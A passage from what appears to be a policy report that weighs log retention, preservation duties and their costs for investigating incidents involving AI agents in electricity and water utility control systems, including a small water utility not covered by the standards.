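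Longer retention changes the most findings, but only if the utility already logs what its agent does. Keeping today's mandatory logs for a year would mainly preserve proof that somebody logged in to `svc-control` at 06:00. A regulator starting from today's rules would therefore do best to require utilities both to log their agents' actions and to keep their logs for a year.

Tamper-evident storage scores zero because nobody alters the records in this test. If the intruder's agent had edited the login log, investigators would need protected copies to keep the origin rated "probable". Decision provenance makes the reason easier to test, but not enough to raise its rating from "probable" to "established".

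Storing the agent's records is cheap. At the earlier rate of 29 megabytes a day, a year of the voltage agent's tool calls takes up about 10.6 gigabytes, and the full text of every model call would take up 210 gigabytes. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte a month, storing the tool calls would cost about $1 a month and storing the text $21. A complete capture of the example network link would cost about $3,900 a month at the same price, so a retention rule should specify which records it covers.

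The paperwork for a one-year retention rule would probably cost more than the disks. FERC estimated that documenting data retention under CIP-015 would take each utility 60 hours and $5,116 a year for the first three years. A one-year retention rule might cost about the same to document, or about $2 million a year across the 400 utilities affected. FERC's estimate for all CIP-015 paperwork comes to about $29,000 per utility a year. Neither estimate includes sensors or storage. The retention rule could improve nine findings for about a sixth of the paperwork cost of CIP-015, which does little for attribution but is still worth having as a defence against intruders.

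The cost of building the gateway and giving each agent its own identity is harder to estimate. It will vary with the age of the SCADA system, and utilities that have to replace an old server will pay far more than those that only have to change a setting.

A preservation duty triggered by the outage would cost even less. If the utility followed the guidance and preserved its records on the day of the outage, it would keep the same nine findings, including the 60-day-old relay change, without storing a year of logs from uneventful months. Unlike a year's retention, the duty would not preserve the record of a change made more than 90 days before the outage, or help with an outage below the reporting threshold.

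### A small utility outside the standards

A town's water utility, or a company that only distributes electricity, may have to keep none of these records. Suppose an agent stops a water utility's pump and a district loses pressure. Neither today's NERC rules nor the 2031 rules would apply. If the agent acted alone and the control system kept no log, investigators could not establish the origin of the command or the reason for it, even in the first week. They might still show that the stopped pump caused the pressure loss, since pressure depends directly on the pump.

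If an operator approved the command, the case could depend on one person's memory. Muncaster reports that 68% of organisations in the SANS survey said losing one or two key people would delay their incident response or put it at severe risk. At a small utility, the same person may have installed the agent, approved its command and restarted the pump.

Small utilities can follow the voluntary guidance too, and a year of the agent's log would fit on a memory stick. With a gateway and that log, the water utility could reach the same findings as the large utility about whether an action came from its own agent and why the agent took it. Without network monitoring, it would still struggle to identify an intruder.

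Tight budgets and old equipment are the main obstacles. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) reports that an industry coalition called in November for better funding for under-resourced operators. In the same article, John Strand, who owns a security company, objects that such recommendations often ignore how hard it is to replace or even isolate systems that have run for decades. His objection applies less to logging a new agent, because the utility can put the gateway in front of the old control system without changing the pump's controller.
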